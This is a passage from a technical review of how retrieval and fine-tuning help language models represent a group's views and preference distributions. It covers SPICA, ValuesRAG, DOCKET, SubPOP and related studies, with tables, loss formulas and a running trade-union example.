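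The raters' scores may understate the benefit of web search, because Gemini sometimes summarised the search results instead of telling a story, and raters marked those answers down. Both kinds of retrieval added detail in some cases. For example, a story about a shared meal in Mexico named many specific dishes and games with retrieval, and was much more generic without it. But raters did not find the stories more culturally informed overall, so a system that gets more facts right about a group may still not write more convincingly as a member of it.

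All the prompts were in English, and the benchmarks covered habits and norms rather than what people want. The Ethiopian result suggests that web search can supply published facts that a small model lacks. Web search would help less with the views of a union's members, which may not be online.

### Choosing examples by how much the group agrees

Retrieval can also supply examples, such as earlier questions and the answers that members liked. This is few-shot prompting in which a program picks the examples for each question, and most systems choose those on the most similar topic. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Spica* that choosing by topic doesn't account for whether an example shows something the group cares about. Two groups may both value accuracy and politeness, for instance, but disagree about which matters more when they conflict.

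SPICA stores each example as a user's request, several possible responses, and individual members' 1-to-5 ratings of how appropriate each response is. It scores every example for a group on two measures, stability and contrast. Stability is the variance of the members' ratings of each response, averaged over the responses and negated so that more agreement gives a higher score. Contrast is the variance of each member's ratings across the responses, averaged over the members, and it shows whether members care which response the model gives. The table shows both calculations for an example with two responses, A and B.

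| Members' ratings | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives A 5 and B 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Everyone gives both 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Half give A 5 and B 1, half give A 1 and B 5 | −4 | 4 |

The example in the top row is the most useful guide to the group's norms, because the members agree and have a strong preference. SPICA combines both measures with topic similarity in a weighted sum. It sets the weights by linear regression, so that the sum predicts how much the group's ratings of a stored example will differ from its ratings for the new request.

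Chen and colleagues tried this with Democrats and Republicans in the United States, dividing each party by whether people regularly took part in religious activities. They recruited 544 people to rate the examples and another 120 to rate answers to 75 new requests on controversial topics. The table shows how many points higher, on the 5-point scale, these 120 people rated GPT-4o's answers with retrieved examples than without.

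| Group | Examples chosen by topic | Examples chosen by SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

When examples were chosen by topic, Republicans preferred answers written without examples, even though the examples included Republicans' own ratings. SPICA removed this disadvantage, but non-religious Democrats gained less than they had with examples chosen by topic. The effects are tiny on a 5-point scale, and no method was significantly better across all four groups. The improvement was just significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044) and just short of significant for religious Republicans (p = 0.051). With four groups to compare, one result like this could easily be due to chance. With Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, SPICA gained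 only 0.005 points.

The design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each example, which is very few for estimating how much a group's members agree. More ratings might improve the method, but the stability score would still favour examples on which members agree. That is sensible for an assistant that should follow a group's norms. When the task is to predict how a group divides over a four-day week, it could hide the disagreement that the model should reproduce.

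Collecting members' ratings is expensive. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model infers how a described persona would answer a set of example questions, and those inferred answers go into the prompt. This may help a model apply what it has already learned about a group consistently, but it adds no new evidence from the group's members.

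### Borrowing answers from similar people

When a survey did not include a given person, retrieval can draw on the answers of similar people who took it. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) does this with the World Values Survey. A language model wrote two summaries for each of the survey's 97,221 respondents, one of the person's values, based on answers to 207 questions, and one of traits such as country, age and religion. To answer for a new person, the program uses embeddings to find the 100 respondents with the most similar traits, and a second model re-ranks them. The three best value summaries go into the prompt, with an instruction to identify the closest match and infer the answer from that respondent's values.

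Seo and colleagues tested the method on people in six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They reduced every answer to one of two sides of its scale, such as agree or disagree, and counted how often the model picked the right one.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Five random worked examples | 51.2% | 51.5% |
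| The person's traits | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Traits and three retrieved summaries | 62.0% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain over asking the question alone came from describing the person. Retrieval added 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Gemini. GPT-4o mini gained most in India, from 61.6% to 70.0%, and least in the United States, from 75.6% to 77.8%. This fits the idea that retrieval helps most where a model has learned least, though six surveys with different questions aren't enough to establish it.

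The scores are hard to judge because the study has no majority-answer baseline. With only two possible answers, always giving the more common one is right for at least half the people. GPT-4o mini with retrieval scored 50.3% in Latin America, and Gemini scored 47.1%, so a method that ignored the individual would have done about as well or better. Seo and colleagues also did not report whether the combined answers reproduce a group's preference distribution, and accuracy for individuals doesn't show this.

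Retrieving more than three summaries did not improve the answers. GPT-4o mini averaged 60.8% with one summary, 62.0% with three, 61.7% with five and 60.7% with ten. In the US survey, going from three to ten summaries lowered the score by four points. Respondents further down the list resemble the person less, so their values are weaker evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the program looked for people similar to a 63-year-old married Protestant man in the United States. It retrieved two men of similar age and religion, one with progressive politics and one with moderate politics. People with the same traits often disagree, which limits how much matching on traits can help.

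### Retrieving a person's own earlier answers

A person's own earlier answers should be better evidence than a stranger's. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested this with a long-running panel of Dutch households. They built a prompt for each respondent from information collected before 2023, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all more recent than the models in the studies above, predict that person's later answers. In one test, the models used 500 people's answers to one-off surveys to predict how they would answer the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics.

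The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The last column shows how far the predicted distribution of answers to a question is from the real one, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Information about the respondent | Answers matched | Distance from real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background traits | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Traits and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
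| The same, plus earlier answers found by keyword | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| The same, plus earlier answers found by embedding | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Retrieval improved the match to the real distributions, but the background traits account for about two thirds of the total improvement and retrieval for about a seventh. Retrieval raised the share of answers matched by only one percentage point. The other two models showed a similar pattern, and keyword search did nearly as well as embedding search for all three. In the top row, the model was given only the question and the possible answers, so it relied on its general assumptions. That row isn't a pooled baseline made from real answers, so the table does not show whether the models beat a simple forecast from survey data.

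The predictions were closest to the real distributions for family, politics and religion, where earlier answers and background traits tend to remain informative. They were furthest off for personality, and for social integration and leisure. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups. It was lower for people with unusual patterns of answers and on questions where people disagreed more, which are often the cases where someone would most want to consult the group.

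Jia and colleagues also clustered respondents by their answers, and did the same with the models' predictions. The two sets of clusters barely agreed. A model may therefore be fairly accurate about the share of respondents who choose each answer, but wrong about which opinions go together. A union could get roughly correct estimates of support for shorter hours and for higher pay, but not learn whether the same members want both.

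### Facts from public comments

A model that predicts survey answers only chooses from a list, but one that advises a group or argues for it must also come up with the right points to raise. US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and let anyone comment before finalising them, and these comments record what many groups asked for in their own words. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and built a test called DOCKETBench from 558 rulemakings. In the test, a model reads the provisions of a proposed rule and writes the points it expects commenters to make. Another model then judges which of these match points in the real comments.

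Claim precision is the share of the model's points that some real commenter also made, and claim recall is the share of real commenters' points that the model also made. Spangher and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt, including personas for seven types of commenter: individuals, industry, labor unions, advocacy groups, expert organisations, governments and law firms.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-5: precision / recall | GPT-5 mini: precision / recall |
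|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% / 37.8% | 19.6% / 40.4% |
| Seven personas, results pooled | 20.3% / 60.4% | 19.8% / 58.7% |
| Two randomly chosen real comments | 20.3% / 29.0% | 19.9% / 32.6% |
| Three retrieved facts | 24.7% / 28.6% | 21.2% / 31.7% |
| Option to search for facts up to three times | 22.5% / 31.3% | 20.9% / 30.5% |

Retrieval gave GPT-5 its highest precision and its lowest recall, meaning that more of what it wrote matched a real comment but it covered fewer of the points people raised. This trade-off might suit someone drafting a single comment, but it would not suit an agency that wants to anticipate every objection. Retrieval raised the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a common way to combine them, from about 24 to 27 for GPT-5 and lowered it from about 26 to 25 for GPT-5 mini. The personas had high recall mostly because they wrote far more points.

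Part of GPT-5's gain probably came from commenting more selectively. Without retrieval, humans had also commented on 47% of the provisions it commented on. With retrieval, this precision rose to 69%, while the share of human-commented provisions it covered fell from 95% to 82%. GPT-5 mini's selectivity hardly changed, and its precision rose much less.

Spangher and colleagues read the result as a sign that the models lacked information rather than instructions. This is plausible, but the retrieved items contained little about what any group wanted from the rule in question. GPT-4o mini had extracted them from comments on other rules, and had been told to keep verifiable facts and leave out opinions. They included statutes, research findings and figures, such as an estimate of the benefits of limiting mercury from power plants. Some were alternatives that commenters had proposed, which are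 closer to preferences but also concerned other rules. The experiment shows that the kinds of facts commenters cite can help a model make points that commenters make. It did not test what happens when a model retrieves a group's stated position on the rule in question.

It also doesn't show which groups benefited. Spangher and colleagues measured how often a model and a real commenter agreed when both addressed the same point. Without a persona, four of the five models agreed least with labor unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with 38% of the unions' points and 68% of governments', and GPT-5 agreed with 61% of the unions' points and 68% of industry's. The paper gives these figures only for runs without additions and runs with personas, not for runs with retrieval. Retrieval could have brought GPT-5 closer to the unions, or it could have raised the model's precision entirely by matching more of industry's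 points.

Other commenters also tended to disagree with unions, so the models' low agreement with unions is not necessarily a bias peculiar to the models. When the researchers compared real comments from different rulemakings at the same agency, the commenters agreed with 14% of the unions' points and with 23% to 36% of other groups' points. About three quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 14% of other groups' points. The researchers conclude in the appendix that the models were no more opposed to labor than other commenters were. Even so, a model that takes the typical commenter's side would serve a union badly.

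Retrieval more clearly helped models source their arguments. In a side experiment, models given no special prompt cited a statute in 1.0% of their points, compared with 15.9% for people. Telling the model to ground its arguments in law raised this to 85.8%, but Spangher and colleagues think many of those citations were invented. With retrieved evidence, the figure was 26.4%, and the model had real sources to draw on.

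### When retrieval replaces a good answer with a worse one

Retrieved text can also make a model worse at something it already did well. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the traits of 4,307 respondents to a US time-use survey and asked each model to split the 1,440 minutes of a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. It then estimated how much traits such as race or marriage shifted the time spent on each activity, both for the real people and in the models' answers. If marriage moves people's time away from work and leisure, for example, it should do the same in a model's answers.

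The models differed from people most consistently in how being Black and living with a spouse affected time use. The researchers therefore built a small collection of academic papers on time use by race and by marital status, and used embeddings to retrieve passages from it. The table gives the cosine similarity between the effects estimated for people and for the models. A value of 1 means a trait shifts time in the same direction for both, and −1 means the opposite direction.

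| Model and trait | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Black | −0.83 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4o, living with a spouse | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Black | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, living with a spouse | 0.70 | −0.02 |

With retrieval, GPT-4o improved a lot on married people, but DeepSeek-V3, which had matched them fairly well, no longer did. Both models improved slightly on Black people, though the models' answers still shifted in nearly the opposite direction from the real answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that retrieval works best when it supplies knowledge the model lacks, and that it can disrupt a model that already gets a trait right.

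This is one case among four, and cosine similarity can exaggerate it because it measures the direction of the effects but not their size. DeepSeek's estimated effects of marriage were small enough that a slight change in the answers could reverse their direction. The effect for sleep was −0.023, with a margin of error of 0.049, so even its sign was uncertain. The prompt template in the paper's appendix lists gender, age, race, education and income, but not marital status. If the prompts left it out, DeepSeek's good match before retrieval may have been partly accidental. It is still worth testing the model with and without retrieval for each subgroup, since an average over these four rows would have hidden the loss.

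### Which material suits which task

The studies support different material for different uses, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Task | Material to retrieve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions about a group | Web pages or a collection with wide coverage | Good for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with more stereotyping |
| Predict the group's preference distribution | The group's real answers to the same or similar questions | Fairly good, but the gains over a description of the people are often modest |
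| Predict one member's answer | That person's earlier answers | Small gains, and weak for unusual people |
| Write in the group's voice | Members' own accounts | Untested in these studies; general cultural material did not raise local raters' scores |
| Advise the group or argue for it | Its stated demands, and facts that support them | Indirect: facts alone raised GPT-5's precision and lowered its recall |

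Retrieved answers help prediction most when they come from questions similar to the one being predicted. Meister and colleagues found that a group's real answers to five similar questions made most models' simulations more accurate. Suh and colleagues also tested such few-shot prompts as a comparison for fine-tuning. General writing about the group is a poor substitute because it seldom includes how many members hold a view. If the union has polled its members on the four-day week, the system should retrieve the whole table of results, with the question's wording, the date and the number of respondents.

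Advising a union requires a poll of its members as well as facts such as the employer's finances and what similar unions have won. A system that ranks passages only by topic may fill the prompt with financial material, because there is more of it. Searching the members' views and the background facts separately, and reserving space in the prompt for each, is safer. Labels should also identify who wrote each passage, so that the model can distinguish what members want from what others say about them.

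## How does fine-tuning teach a model a group's preferences, and how much does it help?

A retrieval system has to find the union's poll for every question. Fine-tuning stores information from the poll in the model's weights, so the prompt needs only the question and the group's name. The developer runs the model on many examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the target) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. What the model learns about the group depends on both the examples and the loss.

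| Training material | In the union example | What lowers the loss | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the community wrote | Members' forum posts and newsletters | More probability on each next word of the text | Which subjects members raise and how they talk about them |
| Responses that members ranked | Two draft replies to a question about pay, with members' votes | More probability on the winning reply relative to the losing one | What kind of reply members like |
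| Survey answers | The poll: 50% for, 30% undecided, 20% against | Probabilities closer to the poll's shares | How opinion divides |

Only the survey records how many members hold each view. A few members may write most of the posts, and when members vote between two replies, usually only the winner is kept.

### Text written by a community

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six copies of a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each on a different community's writing. The six collections of text were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and social media posts with the same three leanings. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed.

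The six community models don't answer the user directly. Each writes a comment on the question, and a larger model then uses the comments. To cover a range of views, it summarises all six. To answer for one group, it picks the comment that fits the group best and answers with that comment in its prompt. To predict how a population divides, it works out a separate distribution dᵢ for each comment and takes a weighted average:

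d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and could be each party's share of registered voters. The larger model needs no training, so the method also works with a vendor's closed model if the vendor provides token probabilities. The method resembles retrieval, except that the passages come from six trained models instead of a collection of documents.

On OpinionQA, post-trained Llama-2-13B picked a group's most common answer 44.8% of the time without the community models and 50.8% with them. With them, ChatGPT improved from 53.1% to 56.4%. The gains were largest for groups defined by political party, as one would expect, since the community models were trained on text sorted by political leaning.

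The method also brought predictions for whole countries closer to real survey answers, but the improvement was 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria. With the base version of Llama-2-13B, predictions for Nigeria got slightly worse. The news and social media text was mostly American. When Feng and colleagues added a seventh model trained on descriptions of African cultural norms, the error for Nigeria and Kenya fell by 6.7% on average. A model trained on Asian norms reduced the error for Japan and India by 5.2%.

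The larger model's answers reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and a third of the sentences in those answers matched no comment.

Picking the most common answer is also easier than predicting what share of respondents chose each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) reran the method on OpinionQA in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. The method cut the error in picking the top answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its predicted shares had a Wasserstein distance of 0.285 from the real ones, much worse than the 0.178 for uniform guessing. They attribute this partly to the post-trained model that gives the final answer, since such models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option.

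Later tests on health questions were discouraging. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the values relevant to a situation, such as autonomy in a decision about vaccination, appeared in a model's answer. Across eight post-trained models, Modular Pluralism covered 20% of these values on average. Simply telling the model to reflect diverse values covered 30%, and did better with all eight models. Modular Pluralism was more competitive at matching distributions. The community models had learned from political and cultural text, so they may have had little to add about medicine. Researchers still use Modular Pluralism as a baseline, for instance in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), and *VISPA* (2026) reuses its benchmarks.

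A union could try fine-tuning a model on its own newsletters and forum posts. The model would probably raise members' concerns in members' terms, which fits the finding by Gerard and colleagues that models fine-tuned on a community's posts keep its typical way of responding. But the model would not learn from the text what proportion of members share those concerns.

### Responses that members ranked

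Ranked responses come closer to what an assistant's users see. For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected them from Reddit, where members of each forum, or subreddit, vote on one another's comments. Each training example contains a subreddit's name, a question posted there and two of the comments it received. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one. This produced over a million pairs from 187 subreddits about finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality.

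They first trained Llama-2-7B to write the preferred comments, with the subreddit's name in front of the question. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs. For a question x in subreddit r, with preferred comment y₁ and other comment y₂, the loss is

−ln σ( β × [ ln( p(y₁ | x, r) / p₀(y₁ | x, r) ) − ln( p(y₂ | x, r) / p₀(y₂ | x, r) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under the first-stage model, which stays fixed. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred comment becomes more likely relative to the other one. A conservative and a liberal subreddit may rank the same two comments in opposite orders. Including r in the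 prompt lets the model learn both rankings, because otherwise the two examples would push the weights in opposite directions.

GPT-4 then judged which of two generated replies would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. In the table, 50% means no difference.

| Subject | Wins against a model trained without subreddit names | Wins with a random subreddit's name against the right name |
|---|---|---|
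| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The model's replies got worse when it was given the wrong community name (second column of results), so it was making some use of the name. The effect was largest in politics, where communities' values differ most obviously. Including the name only in the first stage of training made little difference, so most of the benefit came from training on the rankings.

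Human annotators partly agreed with GPT-4's judgments. On 239 questions from eight subreddits, they chose the community-trained model's reply 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1%, with ties making up the rest. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. The human results were mixed for history, where GPT-4's judgments had shown the largest benefit. Only 58% of the annotators used the subreddit they judged even occasionally, and the annotators were guessing what would get upvotes there rather than saying what they wanted themselves.

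Much of what earns upvotes also seems to be the same across communities. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two real comments had received more upvotes. Giving it the subreddit's name raised its accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.2% in politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% in science.

Ranked pairs have a more basic limit for anyone who wants a preference distribution. If 80% of members prefer one of two replies about the four-day week, the training example records only that this reply won, and a 55–45 split would often produce the same example. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each community as if its members agreed.

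Researchers have since worked on collecting better pairs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the usual way of collecting preferences can't teach a model certain preferences at all, and they released a new data set to address this. The survey by Wu and Bodhwani also lists 2026 work that applies cultural preferences to reward models, which score responses during training.

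### Survey answers as the target

Survey data include the share of a group that gives each answer, which text and rankings leave out. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a data set of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each consisting of a group and its distribution of answers to one question. For training, they used 3,229 questions from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. They excluded the waves that OpinionQA draws on so that OpinionQA could serve as a test. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and form a second test.

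Each of the 22 groups consists of Americans who share a region, education level, gender, race, income band, party, ideology or religion. Every group has the same number of training examples, even though the groups differ widely in size. In one Pew wave, for example, Protestants were 41% of respondents and Muslims 0.7%.

The prompt identifies the group through an answered survey question, such as "Which part of the United States do you currently live in?" with the answer "South". A new question with lettered options follows. The model's token probabilities for the letters are its prediction of how the group's answers are distributed, and the training target is the actual distribution.

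The loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the group's distribution to the model's. If p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a, and q(a) is the model's probability for it, then

KL = the sum, over all answers a, of p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Training minimises the average of this over all questions and groups. In the union example, the members split 50/30/20. For a model that predicts 20/30/50, the calculation is

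0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.275

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. If training moves the prediction to 40/30/30, the loss falls to about 0.03.

Each term is multiplied by the group's share, so the loss is large when many members chose an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. Reverse KL swaps p and q, so it multiplies each term by the model's probability instead. The table shows why this difference matters.

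| Model's prediction | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 1.283 | 0.596 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

Forward KL gives an infinite penalty for predicting that every member is in favour when some are not, while reverse KL gives a moderate one. Forward KL is therefore a good choice for models that tend to put all their probability on one option.

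Neither version accounts for the order of the options, although the Wasserstein distance used for testing does. Suh and colleagues tried training on the Wasserstein distance directly, but the distance on questions outside the training data was about the same. They kept KL, which also works when the options have no order.

They trained the models with LoRA. For a weight matrix W in the original model, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then uses

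W + (α/r) × BA

in place of W. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, here 8, and α scales their effect, here 32. Suh and colleagues applied this to two of the matrices in each attention layer. In Llama-2-7B, each of these has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, while its B and A together have 65,536. Over the model's 32 layers, that makes about 4.2 million trained weights, roughly 0.06% of the total. An organisation could store such an addition as a small file and use it with a base model it already has.

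### How much survey training helps

Suh and colleagues trained four open models and tested them on OpinionQA. The table gives the Wasserstein distance, averaged over all questions and the 22 groups. For comparison, uniform guessing scores 0.178 and samples of real respondents score 0.031.

| Model | Group named in the prompt | With five worked examples as well | After training on SubPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
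| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.166 | 0.094 |

The paper reports a reduction of 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative, although the averages in the table work out at 32% to 40%. Either range is a large improvement. Llama-2-7B barely beat uniform guessing before fine-tuning, but afterwards it beat a model with ten times as many weights that had not been fine-tuned. The gains also carried over to the General Social Survey, where Llama-3-70B went from 0.160 to 0.096.

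The best result, 0.094, is still three times the human floor. A fairer way to judge the improvement is by how much of the closable gap, the original error above this floor, it removed. Training Llama-2-7B closed 38% to 54% of that gap, depending on the group, with an average of 47%. For Llama-3-70B, the averages in the table imply about 41%. In most cases, more than half of the gap remained.

The gains were fairly even across groups, which Suh and colleagues attribute to using the same number of examples for each group. The remaining errors varied more between groups, as these results for Llama-2-7B show.

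| Group | Human floor | Before training | After training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.022 | 0.192 | 0.100 | 54% |
| Republicans | 0.019 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 52% |
| Black Americans | 0.031 | 0.151 | 0.102 | 41% |
| Hindus | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.160 | 39% |
| Muslims | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.159 | 38% |

Pew's panel includes few Hindus and Muslims, so estimates of how these groups answer are uncertain, and the error floor is high. The small samples also make the training targets for these groups noisier. A union branch with 40 members in a poll would have the same problem.

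Suh and colleagues tested worked examples on OpinionQA by adding to the prompt the five training questions most similar to the test question, along with the group's real answer distributions. All four models did worse than with the group's name alone, whereas Meister and colleagues had found that such examples helped most models. Suh and colleagues used base models and required answers in a structured data format, and they suggest the format may have been part of the problem. Their result is therefore weak evidence against using worked examples with current assistants. Training can also directly target the skill of using such examples, as in Group Preference Optimization.

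How much fine-tuning helped depended heavily on the training target. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to give only each group's most common answer, the distance was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 without fine-tuning. Training on the full distribution of each group's answers reduced it to 0.106. Repeating each question 100 times, with answers in proportion to the real shares, did almost as well (0.107) but required far more computation. A union that fine-tunes a model on its polls should therefore train it on the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

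Starting from a post-trained model made less difference than one might expect. Llama-2-7B-chat began at 0.308, far worse than guessing, and fine-tuning lowered this to 0.109. On the General Social Survey, it ended at 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the base model.

More data helped, but with diminishing returns. A random quarter of the training data gave the three smaller models 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that Mistral-7B would reach about 0.07 with 25 times as much data. The existing questions took 53 Pew waves, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so collecting that many new questions from the panel alone would take more than 60 years. Other surveys could supply some of them, but a single organisation is unlikely to close the rest of the gap by polling more.

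### Does the model use the group's name?

A model could improve these averages for all 22 groups by moving towards the American public in general and ignoring the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing their models with a pooled baseline, but they did run a test in which they swapped the group's name.

The test compares one group's real answers with the model's predictions for that group and for other groups. Suppose a model predicts 40/30/30 when the prompt names union members and 25/30/45 when it names managers. The members' real split is 50/30/20, so the distance is 0.10 with the right name and 0.25 with the wrong one. A model that ignored the name would predict 40/30/30 both times, for a distance of 0.10 each time. Swapping the names therefore shows whether a model uses them, which a good average score can't show.

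A model that uses a group's name properly should also make larger errors when given the wrong group's name if that group is less like the right one. For example, the real answers of people who didn't finish high school differ more from those of postgraduates than from those of high-school graduates. Llama-2-7B showed this pattern for education only after fine-tuning, even though the training data included just two of the six education levels. Suh and colleagues found similar patterns for age, party and ideology.

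This is good evidence that the model had learned to condition on the group and didn't improve only through a general shift towards public opinion. It doesn't show that the model gets the size of each difference right. The comparison relies mainly on how similar two heatmaps look, and the researchers ran it on Llama-2-7B, the smallest model.

How well fine-tuning works also depends on whether the training examples name the groups. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on aggregated World Values Survey answers for Mexico, without separate targets for groups within the country. The match with the average Mexican answer improved by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a score that also covers differences between groups fell by 0.010. A model trained on a union's overall results may learn nothing about how its nurses and porters differ.

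### When a small poll is already available

SubPOP is meant for questions nobody has yet asked the group, but an organisation can often ask a few people. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested whether fine-tuning adds anything in that case. They took 20 questions from each of five large surveys in Europe, China and worldwide, trained models on a small random sample of the answers to each question, and compared the predictions with the full survey. They also scored the sample itself as a prediction, a baseline that earlier studies had often left out.

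| Prediction | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| The survey sample, with no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Model after SubPOP-style training | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Model after a second stage of training | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

These distances are not on the 0-to-1 scale, so they can't be compared with those for OpinionQA. SubPOP-style training removed most of the untrained models' error, but the trained models' estimates were only slightly more accurate than the sample they had learned from, except Llama's, which were slightly less accurate. An organisation with such a sample could have used it directly with little loss of accuracy.

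The second stage uses differences between groups. A small sample may contain only a dozen young rural women, so their answers are a noisy guide to what that group thinks. But the sample contains many pairs of groups that differ only in whether people live in the country or a city. Huang and colleagues pooled all the pairs that differ in the same way to estimate the typical shift in answers. They then trained the model so that its prediction for the smaller group in a pair matched its prediction for the larger group plus that shift. They calculate that this reduces the amount of real data needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%.

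The second stage also helped on questions outside the training data, where no sample was available. On new World Values Survey questions, SubPOP-style training lowered Qwen3-32B's error from 0.088 to 0.062, and the second stage lowered it to 0.051. The method assumes, often wrongly, that each trait shifts opinion by the same amount whatever a person's other traits are. If having children makes women in the union keener on a four-day week but makes no difference to men, the average shift would be too small for the women and too large for the men.

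### People's reasons in realistic situations

Even a model that matched the poll perfectly would not have learned why members want a four-day week, and it needs those reasons to advise the union. Members who want time for childcare might be equally well served by shorter school-day shifts, while a full extra day off may matter more to members who are exhausted.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes Re3Culture, a data set that records reasons of this kind. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered over 6,000 questions about realistic situations on subjects such as family duties and work. Each participant chose questions they rated as plausible, important in their culture and likely to get different answers elsewhere. They ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer guided by that ranking, and listed responses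 to avoid. They did this once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected.

The participants also filled in standard questionnaires about their general values, but their answers poorly predicted their priorities in specific situations. When two values had different priority in a situation, a person's questionnaire ranked them correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Priorities also changed with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices.

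The 53% may be too low, because a language model translated the participants' own value labels into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes would push the figure towards chance. It also isn't direct evidence against SubPOP, since the questionnaires ask about abstract values, whereas many of Pew's questions concern specific policies. A union that wants its members' views on working hours should ask for them directly rather than infer them from how much members value security.

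Yao and colleagues also studied an existing data set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which people ranked responses and explained their choices. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. People were not consistently more likely to cite values when two responses expressed very different ones. Training on such pairs, like training on the Reddit votes, may therefore teach a model mostly to write replies that people find useful, and only a little about what the group cares about.

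People can also give the same answer for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the first cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, and the second about public safety and social order. A survey would record the same answer for both, though they might well disagree about a true report that causes panic.

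The participants' stated priorities were informative about their written answers. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with the participant's ranked values, and 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. The modest drop suggests that most of this information comes from knowing which values matter to someone, and less from knowing their exact order.

Yao and colleagues present a data set and an analysis, but their main results don't include a model trained on these reasons. Whether such training would work better than training on survey answers alone is an open question. In their data, people's priorities were most alike within the same culture and subject, and less alike across subjects even within one culture. So reasons that members gave about working hours would probably help a model with a question about overtime, but much less with one about whether to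 strike.

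## What can fine-tuning get wrong while average accuracy rises?

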